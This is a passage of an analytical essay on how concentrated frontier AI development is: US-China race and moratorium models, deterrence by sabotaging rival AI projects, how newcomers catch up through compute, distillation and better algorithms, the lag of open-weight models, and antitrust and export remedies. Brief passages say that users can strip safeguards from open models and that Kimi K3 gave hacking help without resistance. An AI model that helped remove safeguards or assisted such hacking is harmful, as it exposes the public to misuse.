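| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | A joint pause can last if *C* is above | A joint pause is the only stable outcome if *C* is above | What happens if *C* is too low for a joint pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | Both race |
| 73% | 2.8 | 4.3 | Both race |
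| 95% | 3.9 | 3.9 | The leader pauses and the laggard races |

In the top row, both states race if a catastrophe is less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, each state does whatever it expects the other to do, so a moratorium depends on trust. Above 8.9 times, each state would pause regardless of what the other did.

A longer lead makes the leader more willing to pause, as Davidson and Hadshar suggest, and makes a joint race easier to rule out. But it also gives the laggard less chance of winning safely, so the laggard would pause only in the face of a more frightening catastrophe. A merger that lengthened the American lead could therefore make the United States more cautious and China harder to bring into a moratorium.

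Moratoriums are easier to sustain if winning matters less. If the losing state keeps 30% of the value of a safe win, evenly matched states can sustain a moratorium once *C* is above 0.8 instead of 1.6. More uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence also helps, because racing then gives a state less of an advantage.

Roussel and colleagues' model and *Strategic Preemption* reach different conclusions largely because they differ on whether a state can avoid the danger by pausing. In the model, a state that races and wins creates a danger that it could have avoided by pausing. In *Strategic Preemption*, a state that stays out faces the same danger from its rival, so fear of a catastrophe can't deter it from racing.

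Roussel and colleagues make a moratorium look easier than it probably is. In their model, a state that pauses can still win the race, so a "pause" is closer to very careful development than to a ban. The model also ends the race when one state wins, although in reality the loser might go on to build its own superintelligence. Because each state chooses only once, neither can respond if the other breaks a moratorium. Drawing on the older model by Armstrong and colleagues, they expect a moratorium to be harder with more states, but they don't test this.

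They also argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI, and that this fear would raise *C*. Their evidence is mostly from the United States and Britain, including opinion polls, open letters, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump cancelled soon after taking office. They offer little evidence of how the Chinese leadership sees the danger. Two of the paper's seven contributors work with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The calculations don't depend on this affiliation, but the hopeful reading of public opinion deserves some caution.

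### Deterrence by sabotage

In a nuclear standoff, a country that doesn't strike first can stay safe because its rival fears retaliation. *Strategic Preemption* assumes that AGI offers no such protection. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose that rivals deter a state's bid for dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage the project before it succeeds. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

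A rival would start with spying and covert cyberattacks, for instance to sabotage a training run. If those failed, it could attack power supplies or bomb data centres. A state that expected this would gain nothing by racing for dominance, so it would hold back. Hendrycks and his co-authors think such threats already constrain the great powers. To make deterrence more stable, they want states to explain in advance how they would escalate, build data centres away from cities and allow some inspection of one another's projects.

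"Superintelligence Strategy" opposes an American crash programme to build superintelligence, partly because a huge, visible site would alarm China and be easy to attack. The same objection applies to a single national project, at least if it put most of its compute in a few places. A rival would find it harder to stop five companies with scattered data centres.

Deterrence of this kind requires each side to recognise when the other is making a bid for dominance. Satellites can find a large data centre, but they can't show whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. AI also tends to improve in small steps, so it's hard to say which step would justify an attack. A state might attack too early and start a conflict over an ordinary product, or wait until its rival was too far ahead to catch.

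Sabotage might not achieve much either. Final training runs take only a small part of a developer's research compute, so spoiling one would leave most of the developer's research intact. Developers can also save copies of a model during training and restart from the latest. An attacker would probably have to destroy many chips to cause a lasting delay, which would be much harder to do in secret.

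The most serious objection is that an attack could start a war. Arbel and Tokson point out that a state facing defeat might decide to strike with its existing weapons, perhaps including nuclear ones, rather than wait. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on the fear of attack to prevent a race, but in a crisis the same fear could lead one side to strike first.

Arbel and Tokson also doubt that an AI lead would be as decisive as this assumes. Many of China's nuclear systems aren't connected to networks, so even very advanced AI might be unable to disable them. If both governments shared this doubt, neither would have much reason to bomb the other's data centres. But each may read the other's investment as preparation for an attack and respond by investing more, which leaves both less secure. A national project set up expressly to beat China would strengthen that impression.

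### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

After Trump met Xi in September 2026, the US government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, Axios reported. China called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement. The two governments planned to hold their next exchange by November.

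An incident channel could prevent some of the misunderstandings that make sabotage dangerous. If a Chinese data centre suddenly failed, for instance, Beijing could ask about it before deciding the United States was responsible. A moratorium would need much more, because each government would have to check what the other was doing with its chips.

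## Whether outsiders can still catch up

A fall from five frontier developers to three would matter less if newcomers could easily replace the two that left. Customers would soon have other suppliers, and a leader that raised its prices would attract new competitors. But the remaining developers would find it harder to slow down together, because an outsider could overtake them while they waited.

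### When the threat of entry is enough

The economist Baumol (1982), in *Contestable Markets*, presented a theory that he had developed with John Panzar and Robert Willig. They argued that even a monopolist has to keep its prices low if other firms can enter its market freely and leave it without loss. A perfectly contestable market meets three conditions:

- A newcomer can use production methods as good as the incumbents', and customers consider its product just as good.
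- It can judge whether entry will pay from the prices that incumbents charge before it arrives.
- When it leaves, it can recover what it spent on entering, apart from normal wear and depreciation.

Suppose a monopolist has costs of $10 billion a year, including a normal return for its investors, and charges its customers $12 billion. A newcomer with the same costs could charge $11.5 billion, take all the customers, earn an extra $1.5 billion a year and leave once the monopolist cut its price. Baumol calls this hit-and-run entry. The monopolist can prevent it only by charging no more than $10 billion.

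Now suppose $3 billion of the newcomer's entry costs are lost for good. It would need two years at its lower price to earn that back, and the monopolist would probably respond much sooner. So the newcomer stays out, and the monopolist can keep charging $12 billion.

Baumol offered perfect contestability as a benchmark and warned that real markets rarely, if ever, reach it.

### How frontier AI measures up

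AI chips come close to meeting the third condition because their owners can rent them out. By Epoch AI's figures, Anthropic pays SpaceX up to $15 billion a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site, which would cover the $12.9 billion cost of Colossus 1 in about a year. SpaceX would be unlikely to get that much rent if compute were plentiful.

Once a training run is finished, the developer can't get back the money it spent on chip time and electricity, and the resulting model loses value as soon as rivals release something better. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) cites an estimate of $130 million for the compute that trained Google's Gemini Ultra in 2023. Du gives $340 million for OpenAI's later GPT-4.5. The full loss would be much larger, since final training runs account for only a small part of research spending.

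Newcomers can't count on incumbents keeping their prices the same either, because a developer can change its prices in a day, while training a new model takes months. In May 2024, DeepSeek began selling access to a model for $0.14 per million tokens (the word fragments that language models process). That same month, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-4-level performance from $30 to $5, and it soon introduced a smaller model at $0.15. Du finds that prices in general fell faster after that.

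The evidence on quality is more favourable to newcomers. In September 2023, GPT-4 had a large lead over every other model. By November 2024, 16 developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra. On a popular leaderboard where users compare answers independently of the developers, the top model would beat the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time.

xAI was one of the newcomers. It reached the leaderboard's top three within 17 months of its founding, which Korinek and Vipra take as a sign of how contestable frontier AI is for anyone "willing to spend the requisite amounts". That is a much weaker kind of contestability than Baumol's. It lets a very rich founder into the field, but it doesn't protect customers from high prices unless such founders keep appearing.

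### Why the price of entry keeps rising

Developing a model has a large fixed cost, but answering one more question costs little. The biggest developers therefore benefit from economies of scale, because they can spread the cost of training over more customers. They also benefit from economies of scope, because the same model can edit text, write software and answer medical questions. Korinek and Vipra report that over 15 years, the compute used to train leading models grew about 4.1 times a year, and spending on it grew about 3.1 times a year.

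Whether rising research costs drive out smaller developers depends on how fast the market grows. If developers together earn $100 billion a year after the cost of serving customers, and each must spend $20 billion a year on research to stay at the frontier, the market can support five of them. If research costs then triple, the market can still support five developers if it also triples, but only three if it doubles.

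In 2024, Korinek and Vipra couldn't say whether developers' revenue or the cost of keeping up would grow faster. Since then, revenue has probably grown faster for at least one developer. Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold in 2025, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI's computing capacity grew about fourfold. Matching that growth would have raised Anthropic's computing costs less than fourfold, because chips also became more cost-effective. Revenue growth helps developers that already have customers, but it doesn't help a newcomer pay for its first model.

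Data is another barrier. Google can train on YouTube videos and xAI on posts from X, while many websites now block AI developers from collecting their content. One study that Korinek and Vipra cite found that 79% of American news sites blocked OpenAI's data-collection programs. Developers can replace some of the missing text with synthetic data, but generating it takes compute, which outsiders also lack.

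Network effects protect leading AI developers less than they protect social networks. People join Facebook because their friends use it, but a ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up. User data does improve models somewhat, but if each extra batch helps less than the one before, a developer that is behind gains more from its next batch than the leader does. Korinek and Vipra are more concerned about customers' reluctance to switch and about leaders using their best models to speed up their own research.

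### Renting, hiring and copying

Renting is the fastest way to get compute, but it takes a lot of money and an owner with chips to spare. At the rent Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX, matching the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would cost up to about $90 billion a year. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic paid well above the usual price, so a newcomer that can wait might pay less.

Leaders can close this route by reserving capacity years ahead, as Anthropic did with Amazon and Google in April 2026. A newcomer can't easily get around such deals by ordering its own chips, because all chip designers depend on a few suppliers of memory and packaging. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, exceeds 4,000 for memory and 8,000 for packaging.

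Exclusive contracts can also keep newcomers out. Microsoft was once OpenAI's only cloud provider, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to stifle OpenAI while building its own models. OpenAI has since signed cloud contracts with Google and Amazon, so it no longer depends on Microsoft alone. In 2024, OpenAI itself asked its investors not to fund its rivals.

If a frontier developer fails, a newcomer may be able to rent its chips, but only if they stand idle or come onto the open market. If they pass directly to a surviving rival, the newcomer faces a stronger competitor and has no more compute than before.

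A newcomer can hire people who know what the leaders don't publish. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, for example. But researchers prefer to work where they have plenty of compute and skilled colleagues, so newcomers usually have to pay them extra to leave a market leader, as Korinek and Vipra note. Training more people with the necessary skills also takes years.

Large companies can absorb newcomers by hiring their staff and licensing their technology. In March 2024, Microsoft hired the founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and paid $650 million to license its technology. Amazon made a similar deal with Adept, and Google with Character.AI. Korinek and Vipra think the rising cost of frontier models was an important reason for these deals.

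Newcomers could once catch up most easily by using published research, since they needed only people who could understand the papers and enough compute to apply them. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. Most laboratories stopped sharing such findings freely after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022.

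DeepSeek's quick answer to OpenAI's o1 showed that secrecy doesn't always stop methods from spreading. Arbel and Tokson contrast AI with stealth aircraft and extreme-ultraviolet lithography, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. Those leads rest on factories and on manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. AI methods spread more easily, through papers, released products and people who change jobs. But a frontier developer also needs data centres, which are closer to the lithography case.

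A newcomer can also train its model on the answers of a leader's model, a technique called distillation. This saves much of the work of finding out what good answers look like. DeepSeek's V3 model repeatedly identified itself as ChatGPT, which suggests that its training data contained a lot of ChatGPT's output. According to Arbel and Tokson, Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which makes each account hard to tell from an ordinary busy customer.

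A leader can block suspicious accounts, hide its models' reasoning or keep its best models for internal use. The last option is the most effective, but it means giving up revenue from those models.

Distillation may also miss some abilities. British and American government institutes tested Kimi K3, a Moonshot AI model that anyone can download, and found it far behind the leading American models at offensive hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation as a possible explanation. For example, if the leading models refuse most requests for help with hacking, their answers offer little hacking skill to copy. This is only a guess about one model, but if it is right, even a newcomer that copies well might fall short in areas that the leaders restrict.

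### Better algorithms and a moving target

More efficient algorithms let a developer train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. To catch up this way, a newcomer needs good researchers and enough compute to test their ideas. A leader can respond by keeping its own methods secret and copying the newcomer's. After the release of DeepSeek's R1 model, Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had done so well.

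Suppose a newcomer has a tenth of a leader's compute and never adds any more. If algorithms become *g* times as efficient every year, it can match the leader's present model after

$$t = \frac{\ln 10}{\ln g} \text{ years}$$

This gives 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year and 1.3 years if it grows sixfold each year. Both rates are assumptions chosen to give a range.

The leader can use better algorithms too, and it keeps adding chips. Whether an outsider can catch up therefore depends on effective compute, which is the amount of compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The table assumes that both developers have equally good algorithms and that the leader's compute quadruples every year, as OpenAI's did in 2024 and 2025.

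| | Efficiency triples every year | Efficiency grows sixfold every year |
|---|---|---|
| Time until the newcomer matches the leader's present model, if its compute stays the same | 2.1 years | 1.3 years |
| Leader's advantage in effective compute by then | About 180 times | About 60 times |
| Newcomer's lag if its compute also quadruples every year | 11 months | 9 months |

In the first two rows, the newcomer reaches its original target, but by then the leader's advantage has grown far beyond the initial tenfold. In the last row, the advantage stays tenfold permanently, and the newcomer reaches each level of capability 9 to 11 months after the leader. Faster algorithmic progress shortens this lag but can't remove it.

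To catch up, a newcomer has to increase its compute faster than the leader or find methods the leader doesn't have. If the leader's compute grows about fourfold a year, a newcomer with equal methods and a tenth of the compute would need to grow its own about 8.6-fold a year to catch up in three years.

DeepSeek is the best-known example of a developer training a strong model with relatively little compute. Du reports that DeepSeek-V3 needed about 115 times fewer calculations to train than GPT-4.5 and cost $5.4 million, compared with $340 million. He credits a design that uses only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion parameters for each token. But the two models weren't equally capable, the figures leave out the research behind the models, and larger developers can use the same kind of design.

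The calculation also assumes that better algorithms help large and small developers equally. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) casts doubt on this. Most of the improvements it tested gave small gains at any scale. Together, they made training less than ten times as efficient and accounted for roughly 10% of the total progress at 2023 levels of compute. Two larger improvements increased efficiency more for developers who used more compute. One was the move from an older design, which read text one token at a time, to transformers. The other was a change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data.

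Suppose a new method makes a leader's training five times as efficient but a newcomer's only twice as efficient, because the newcomer trains smaller models. A tenfold gap in effective compute then grows to 25-fold. If future improvements follow this pattern, the estimates of 2.1 and 1.3 years are too optimistic for a developer whose compute stays the same.

But even a small share of today's frontier compute is large by past standards. A newcomer with a tenth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have about 174,000 H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI had two years earlier. It could benefit from methods that only began to help at OpenAI's 2023 scale. Gains that depend on scale make the current frontier much harder for it to reach than an older one. The experiments also cover only the first stage of training, so they don't show whether later stages, such as training a model to reason, favour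 large developers in the same way.

### How far behind the followers are

The best available measurements compare closed models, which users can reach only through their developers, with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests. The gap was about eight points, similar to the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI found a gap of three months and seven points.

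In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured only hacking ability. It found that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

Other tests give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months on hacking in October 2026, and about seven months on a test of understanding IKEA furniture assembly. The two organisations used different hacking tests, so the October result doesn't necessarily mean that the gap in hacking has widened since AISI's study.

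These lags are short compared with the nine to 11 months in the calculation. All Chinese companies together owned about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, while OpenAI alone was using 1.7 million. A single Chinese developer therefore probably had a small fraction of OpenAI's compute, perhaps a tenth. If so, either the followers get a lot of help from the leaders' methods and outputs, or the tests understate how far behind they are.

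There is some evidence that public tests overstate how good open models are. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public tests with results on tests whose questions are private, and suggests that public tests underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. Developers may train on material that resembles the public questions, which would raise their models' scores more than it improves the models at other tasks. But private tests can also exaggerate the gap, because some people who run them use outside companies to host the open models, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

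A lag in months also doesn't show how far ahead the newest closed model is. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives an example from June 2026. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on a widely used index, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 had reached the same score. But Claude Fable 5, the best closed model at the time, scored 60, and nobody could yet know how long an open model would take to match it.

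The comparisons also leave out models that leaders use internally before releasing them. AISI's result covers only hacking and can't be extended to other skills. None of these tests shows whether a follower has enough compute to serve many customers, which it needs to earn revenue from a good model and buy more chips.

A follower that never takes the lead can still limit what leaders charge for older capabilities. When DeepSeek released R1, it charged $0.55 per million tokens, 96% less than OpenAI charged for o1. Du concludes that o1's price reflected market power rather than cost, although DeepSeek might have been more efficient or willing to sell at a loss.

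Du estimates that prices halve every 1.1 years for the cheapest models and every 1.6 years for mid-priced ones, while prices for the most expensive follow no clear trend. This would fit a market where outsiders can compete just behind the frontier but much less easily at it. However, Du groups models by price, so a model that becomes cheap drops out of the most expensive group, and that alone could make prices at the top look stable.

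### A runner-up that gained ground

Anthropic shows how a smaller developer can close in on a leader. Its spending on cloud computing was just over 40% of OpenAI's in both 2024 and 2025. Then demand for its models surged, especially for programming. Its annualized revenue grew from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly near $45 billion by May, according to Epoch AI. It used the money to rent more chips, and its compute spending reportedly rose from about $3 billion in the first quarter to $6 billion in the second.

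By the third quarter, Anthropic had considerably narrowed its gap with OpenAI in compute spending, without waiting for OpenAI to slow down or leave. A slight quality advantage in a popular product can apparently bring in enough revenue to overcome a large disadvantage in compute.

Anthropic was hardly an outsider. Its founders had worked at OpenAI, it had investment from Amazon and Google, and by the end of 2025 it was one of the largest users of compute. Its rise is good evidence that the order among the leading developers can change, but not that a company starting in 2026 could join them.

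xAI's history suggests that money alone isn't enough. It quickly produced a competitive model, but it left much of its compute idle and then rented it to a rival with more customers. Entering the frontier and staying there took different strengths.

### What easy catching up does to the race

If rivals can copy every advance, a developer has less to gain from making one. Gan analyzes the extreme case, in which all developers publish their capability findings immediately and so share one frontier. He calls this open source in its ideal form. Publishing findings differs from releasing a model's parameters, which may reveal little about how the developer trained it.

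With a shared frontier, no developer can get ahead, so only discounting and safety matter. If one of three equal developers cuts its research enough to delay the frontier by a third of a month, it loses a third of a month's discounting, *r*/3, and gains a third of a month's safety benefit, *V*/3. The thirds cancel, so the developer accepts the delay if

$$V \ge r$$

This condition is the same as under a common rule on speed, so average research again falls to 0.06% of compute. It sets only the average, so one developer could do most of the research while the others relied on it.

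Gan acknowledges that real publication would fall short of this, because developers would publish late and keep some research private. His model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read whatever was published. Even a short lag leaves much of the contest in place. By Gan's formula, a four-month head start over two otherwise equal rivals raises a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 40%.

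Today's open models are even further from the ideal, because the developers that release them are mostly followers. A leader still has the best model for several months. It may feel more pressure to hurry, since it can charge a high price only until a free equivalent appears. Gan's model of the race can't capture this pressure because it has only a single prize, at the end.

The effect of a joint slowdown by the leaders depends on how the followers keep up. If the followers rely mainly on their own research, they could pass leaders that paused for a year, since they are probably less than a year behind. If they rely mainly on distillation and on learning from the leaders which methods work, their progress would slow too. The short lags and DeepSeek-V3's tendency to identify itself as ChatGPT suggest that copying matters, but nobody has measured how much. A leader therefore can't be sure it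 would keep its lead if it paused.

Misuse is a separate objection to openness. Gan's model treats the danger as misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers didn't intend. Slower research reduces that danger in his model, but it doesn't stop a criminal from using an AI that is already available. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) points out that users can remove an open model's safeguards, including those that limit help with hacking or biology. When the British and American institutes tested Kimi K3, it helped with hacking tasks without resistance.

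This problem becomes more urgent as open models lag less far behind closed ones. Developers of closed models can restrict dangerous abilities while software companies fix the weaknesses those models find. Once an open model has the same abilities, nobody can withdraw them. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports AISI's warning that the narrowing gap gives defenders less time to prepare.

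Developers could reduce the risk of misuse by sharing findings only with one another. That might still remove much of the incentive to race, but it would exclude the outsiders who most need the information to catch up. The leaders would race less and face fewer new competitors, which is close to what critics of the antitrust exemption already suspect they want.

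## Whether concentration can be undone

Even if no outsider catches up, compute could still spread to more owners and developers. How fast it can spread depends mainly on how quickly the world adds chips. While the total grows fast, a change in who buys the new chips is enough to spread ownership. If growth slows, the largest owners would have to give up chips they already have for ownership to spread.

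### How quickly shares can change

Suppose some owners hold a share *s* of the world's AI compute, the total grows *G*-fold in a year, and these owners take a share *b* of the additions. Their share at the end of the year is

$$\frac{s+b(G-1)}{G}$$

If total compute triples, an owner that buys none falls to a third of its former share. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% at the end of 2025. The table applies the formula to that estimate, and the results are arithmetic, not forecasts by Epoch AI.

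| Growth in world compute over a year | Five owners' share if they buy nothing | Most they can take of the additions and still fall to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 24% | 40% |
| 2.5 times | 28% | 36% |
| 2 times | 36% | 29% |
| 1.5 times | 47% | 8% |
| 1.3 times | 55% | Not possible |

World compute roughly tripled in 2025, so the top row is closest to recent experience. Quarterly additions have grown by an average of 2.5 times a year since 2024. Epoch AI sees some signs that this growth is slowing, but they could be due to chance. In the bottom row, the five owners would have to buy nothing and also give up about 8% of their chips. If they kept taking 71% of the additions, they would have to give up about 30%.

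In the quarter to 25 October 2026, Nvidia's largest cloud and internet customers, or hyperscalers, bought $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-centre products, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is 56%, down from about 69% a year earlier. If total compute tripled in a year and the five owners took 56% of the new compute, their share would fall from 71% to 61%.

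But Google and Amazon also get chips of their own design. Nvidia accounts for just over 60% of total compute. If it also supplied 60% of new compute, and the five owners took 56% of that plus everything from other designers, they would get about 74% of the new compute. Their share of the total would then rise slightly. The 74% is an upper limit, because Chinese companies buy Huawei's chips and Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's, so it is unclear whether ownership is spreading at all. Libnanews' *Nvidia* (2026) reports that the other buyers' share of Nvidia's sales even fell in the latest quarter, from 45.3% to 44.1%.

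More owners of compute wouldn't necessarily mean more frontier developers, because many of the new owners are specialised cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which rent their chips to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

### How long AI chips stay useful

If the world's total compute stopped growing, ownership would change only as fast as owners replaced old chips. Suppose chips of all ages are equally common and the five owners buy 40% of the replacements. Their share would fall from 71% to 50% in about two years if chips last three years, about four if they last six, and almost seven if they last ten.

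Estimates of a chip's useful life differ by several years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* puts it at one to three years, partly because faster chips soon make old ones uneconomic. It also relies on an unnamed Google architect who said that heavy use wears chips out within three years. The software engineer Sean Goedecke doubts that the architect knew the actual failure rates. He points out that Google claims to run eight-year-old chips at full capacity. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who said in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip from 2020.

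Company accounts are a weak guide to how long servers last, because assuming a longer life raises reported profits. In January 2025, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development. Meta extended its estimate to 5.5 years, which added $2.59 billion to its 2025 net income, according to Hudson Labs.

A public laboratory has less reason to overstate how long its chips last. Chips in the French supercomputer Jean Zay do intensive work for five to six years and then lighter work for several more, according to *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026).

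Market prices give mixed evidence about how long AI chips stay useful. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports that by March 2026 a second-hand A100 cost $1,900, 84% less than at its launch, and its predecessor, the V100, cost $60. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025) also cites H100 rents, which had fallen by about 70% from their peak by December 2025, as evidence against long lives. But Observer's *Even Nvidia's Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang's Rubin Chips* (2026) reports that in November 2026, Nvidia said customers renewing multiyear rentals of the H100's generation were paying up to twice the original rate. Nvidia benefits from the belief that its chips last, and "up to" describes the best cases. Still, a working life of five or six years looks realistic, at least while chips are scarce.

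While total compute is growing fast, how long chips last hardly affects each actor's share of it. If the total triples every year, today's chips will make up less than 4% of it in three years, even if they all still work.

Buildings and power connections last much longer than chips. ServerNews' *Microsoft увеличила срок службы ЦОД до 25 лет* reports that in October 2026 Microsoft raised the expected life of its data centres from 15 years to 25. An owner can put new chips in an old site, while a newcomer may need a new site and permission to build on it. The largest owners' advantage could therefore outlast several generations of chips.

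### Mergers and exclusive contracts

In the United States, the Clayton Act lets the government sue to stop a merger that may substantially reduce competition. Companies must report large deals in advance and usually wait 30 days, so the authorities can act before the companies combine.

Undoing a completed merger is much slower. In December 2020, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook, now Meta, over its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. A judge ruled against the FTC in November 2025 because the agency hadn't shown that Meta still had a monopoly. TikTok and YouTube had become strong competitors. AI changes even faster. If the world's compute tripled every year, it would grow 243-fold during a five-year case.

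Companies can also avoid a formal merger. In December 2025, Nvidia licensed the technology of the chip start-up Groq and hired its founder, in a deal reportedly worth $20 billion. Groq continued as a separate company. Authorities can still treat such a deal as a merger, but they first have to show that merger law applies. Britain's competition authority treated Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff as a merger before clearing it in 2024.

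The government would probably rely on the Sherman Act to challenge exclusive cloud contracts. The closest recent case concerns Google's contracts to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. The government sued in October 2020 and won in August 2024. In September 2025, the judge banned exclusive contracts for Google's search engine and its Gemini app. But he let Google keep paying for default placement and didn't make it sell its Chrome browser, partly because AI chatbots had begun to compete with search. Google appealed in January 2026.

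Negotiation can be faster. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's compute in January 2025 and its right to match competing offers that October. In return for the wider October agreement, OpenAI promised to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, and a small developer couldn't have offered anything similar.

Ending an exclusive contract doesn't free chips that are already rented out. Suppliers may also favour certain customers without one. The chip designer AMD has given Meta and OpenAI each the right to buy up to 160 million of its shares if they meet conditions that include buying its chips, according to Observer's *Lisa Su Is Giving AMD's Biggest A.I. Customers a Stake* (2026). AMD has also agreed to buy $2.5 billion of Anthropic's shares when Anthropic goes public. These ties matter because AMD can't meet demand and has to decide who gets chips first.

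### Access, public compute and exports

A duty to give rivals access would go further than a ban on exclusive contracts. American courts rarely impose such a duty on a company that hasn't broken the law. In the Google case, the judge ordered the company to share some search data with qualified competitors, but only as a remedy for its earlier conduct.

European law offers more tools against concentration. The EU's Data Act, which took effect in September 2025, requires cloud providers to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, bans charges for switching. The Digital Markets Act lets the European Commission impose duties on companies it designates as gatekeepers. In November 2025, the Commission began investigating whether to apply that designation to Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services. It aimed to finish within a year. Companies have six months to comply after they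 are designated.

*The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (Marciniak, 2026) describes two limits to easier switching. A customer that has adapted its data, security and staff training to one provider pays a lot to leave, and several apparently competing models may run on the same cloud. Neither law requires an owner to reserve chips for a competitor. A duty to rent out 10% of Google's compute at the end of 2025 would have freed about 500,000 H100-equivalents, almost as many as SpaceXAI was using. But the duty would also have to cover price and quality, because otherwise Google could charge too much or offer only its oldest chips.

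Governments can also buy compute themselves, which doesn't require a court case. Britain opened its Isambard-AI supercomputer in July 2025, less than two years after announcing it. Its 5,448 Nvidia chips provide about 0.3% as much compute as OpenAI was using at the end of that year. The EU plans larger "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each, and it amended its supercomputing law in January 2026 to allow them. If each chip equals 2.5 H100s, the first site opens at the end of 2027, and OpenAI's compute quadruples every year until then, the site would have less than 1% as much compute as OpenAI.

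Public compute at this scale won't create a frontier competitor, but it can help check the leading companies' claims. Marciniak argues that universities need enough capacity to test these claims without depending on the companies they are evaluating.

Export policy determines which countries can buy advanced chips. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows the US Commerce Department to change its licensing rules quickly. In May 2025, the department dropped a rule it had published four months earlier that would have capped sales to most countries. In January 2026, it began to consider licences for selling Nvidia's H200 to China.

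Loosening export controls doesn't guarantee large sales. In the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia shipped $2.4 billion of older data-centre products to China, about 2% of its data-centre revenue, and its forecast for the next quarter assumes none. Tighter controls can be evaded. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes the difference as consistent with smuggling.

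Export policy also has a strategic drawback that the other remedies don't. Selling more chips to China would make compute less concentrated among states, but it would strengthen the country that American leaders most want to stay ahead of.

None of these measures breaks up the concentration among suppliers of packaging, lithography and raw materials. For instance, China produces almost all of the world's gallium, a metal used in some chips. But Akimitsu argues that geology does not cause this concentration, because gallium is a trace by-product of common aluminium ores. Other countries could build their own refineries, so the concentration is reversible in principle, but only as fast as governments can pay for and build new plants.

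### When a lead pays for itself

A remedy that takes five years will fail if the leader's advantage grows faster than the remedy can reduce it. Marciniak describes how this could happen. More compute produces better models, better models attract customers, and their payments buy more compute.

This loop widens a lead only if each 1% difference in compute this year leads to a difference of more than 1% next year. Economists call this ratio an elasticity. Suppose a leader has four times as much compute as its rival. If the elasticity is 0.5, the leader will have twice as much next year and 1.4 times as much the year after. If the elasticity is 1.2, it will have 5.3 times as much and then 7.4 times as much.

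Nobody has measured how much a gain in capability adds to an AI developer's budget. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) say they would like companies to help estimate it. They note that investors, rather than customers, still fund most of the developers' spending. A leader could therefore lose its advantage if investors lost confidence, even while its revenue was growing. Anthropic's rise in 2026 also shows that the loop between capability and budget can work for a runner-up with a popular product.

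Falling prices make a lead harder to keep. Nvidia said in November 2026 that the price AI services charge for tokens had dropped by nearly 60% since May. A developer whose prices fell that much would have to sell about 2.5 times as many tokens to earn the same revenue.

A company could use political influence to protect its lead even after its commercial advantages had weakened. Akimitsu cites the economist Luigi Zingales, who argues that market power gives a company the money and the motive to seek political power, which it can then use to protect its market.

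AI companies already spend heavily on politics, but they don't all support the same side. Leading the Future, a political fund that favours light regulation, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports stricter rules. With fewer developers, there might be nobody with enough money and interest to oppose a leader's lobbying.

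### AI that speeds up its owner's research

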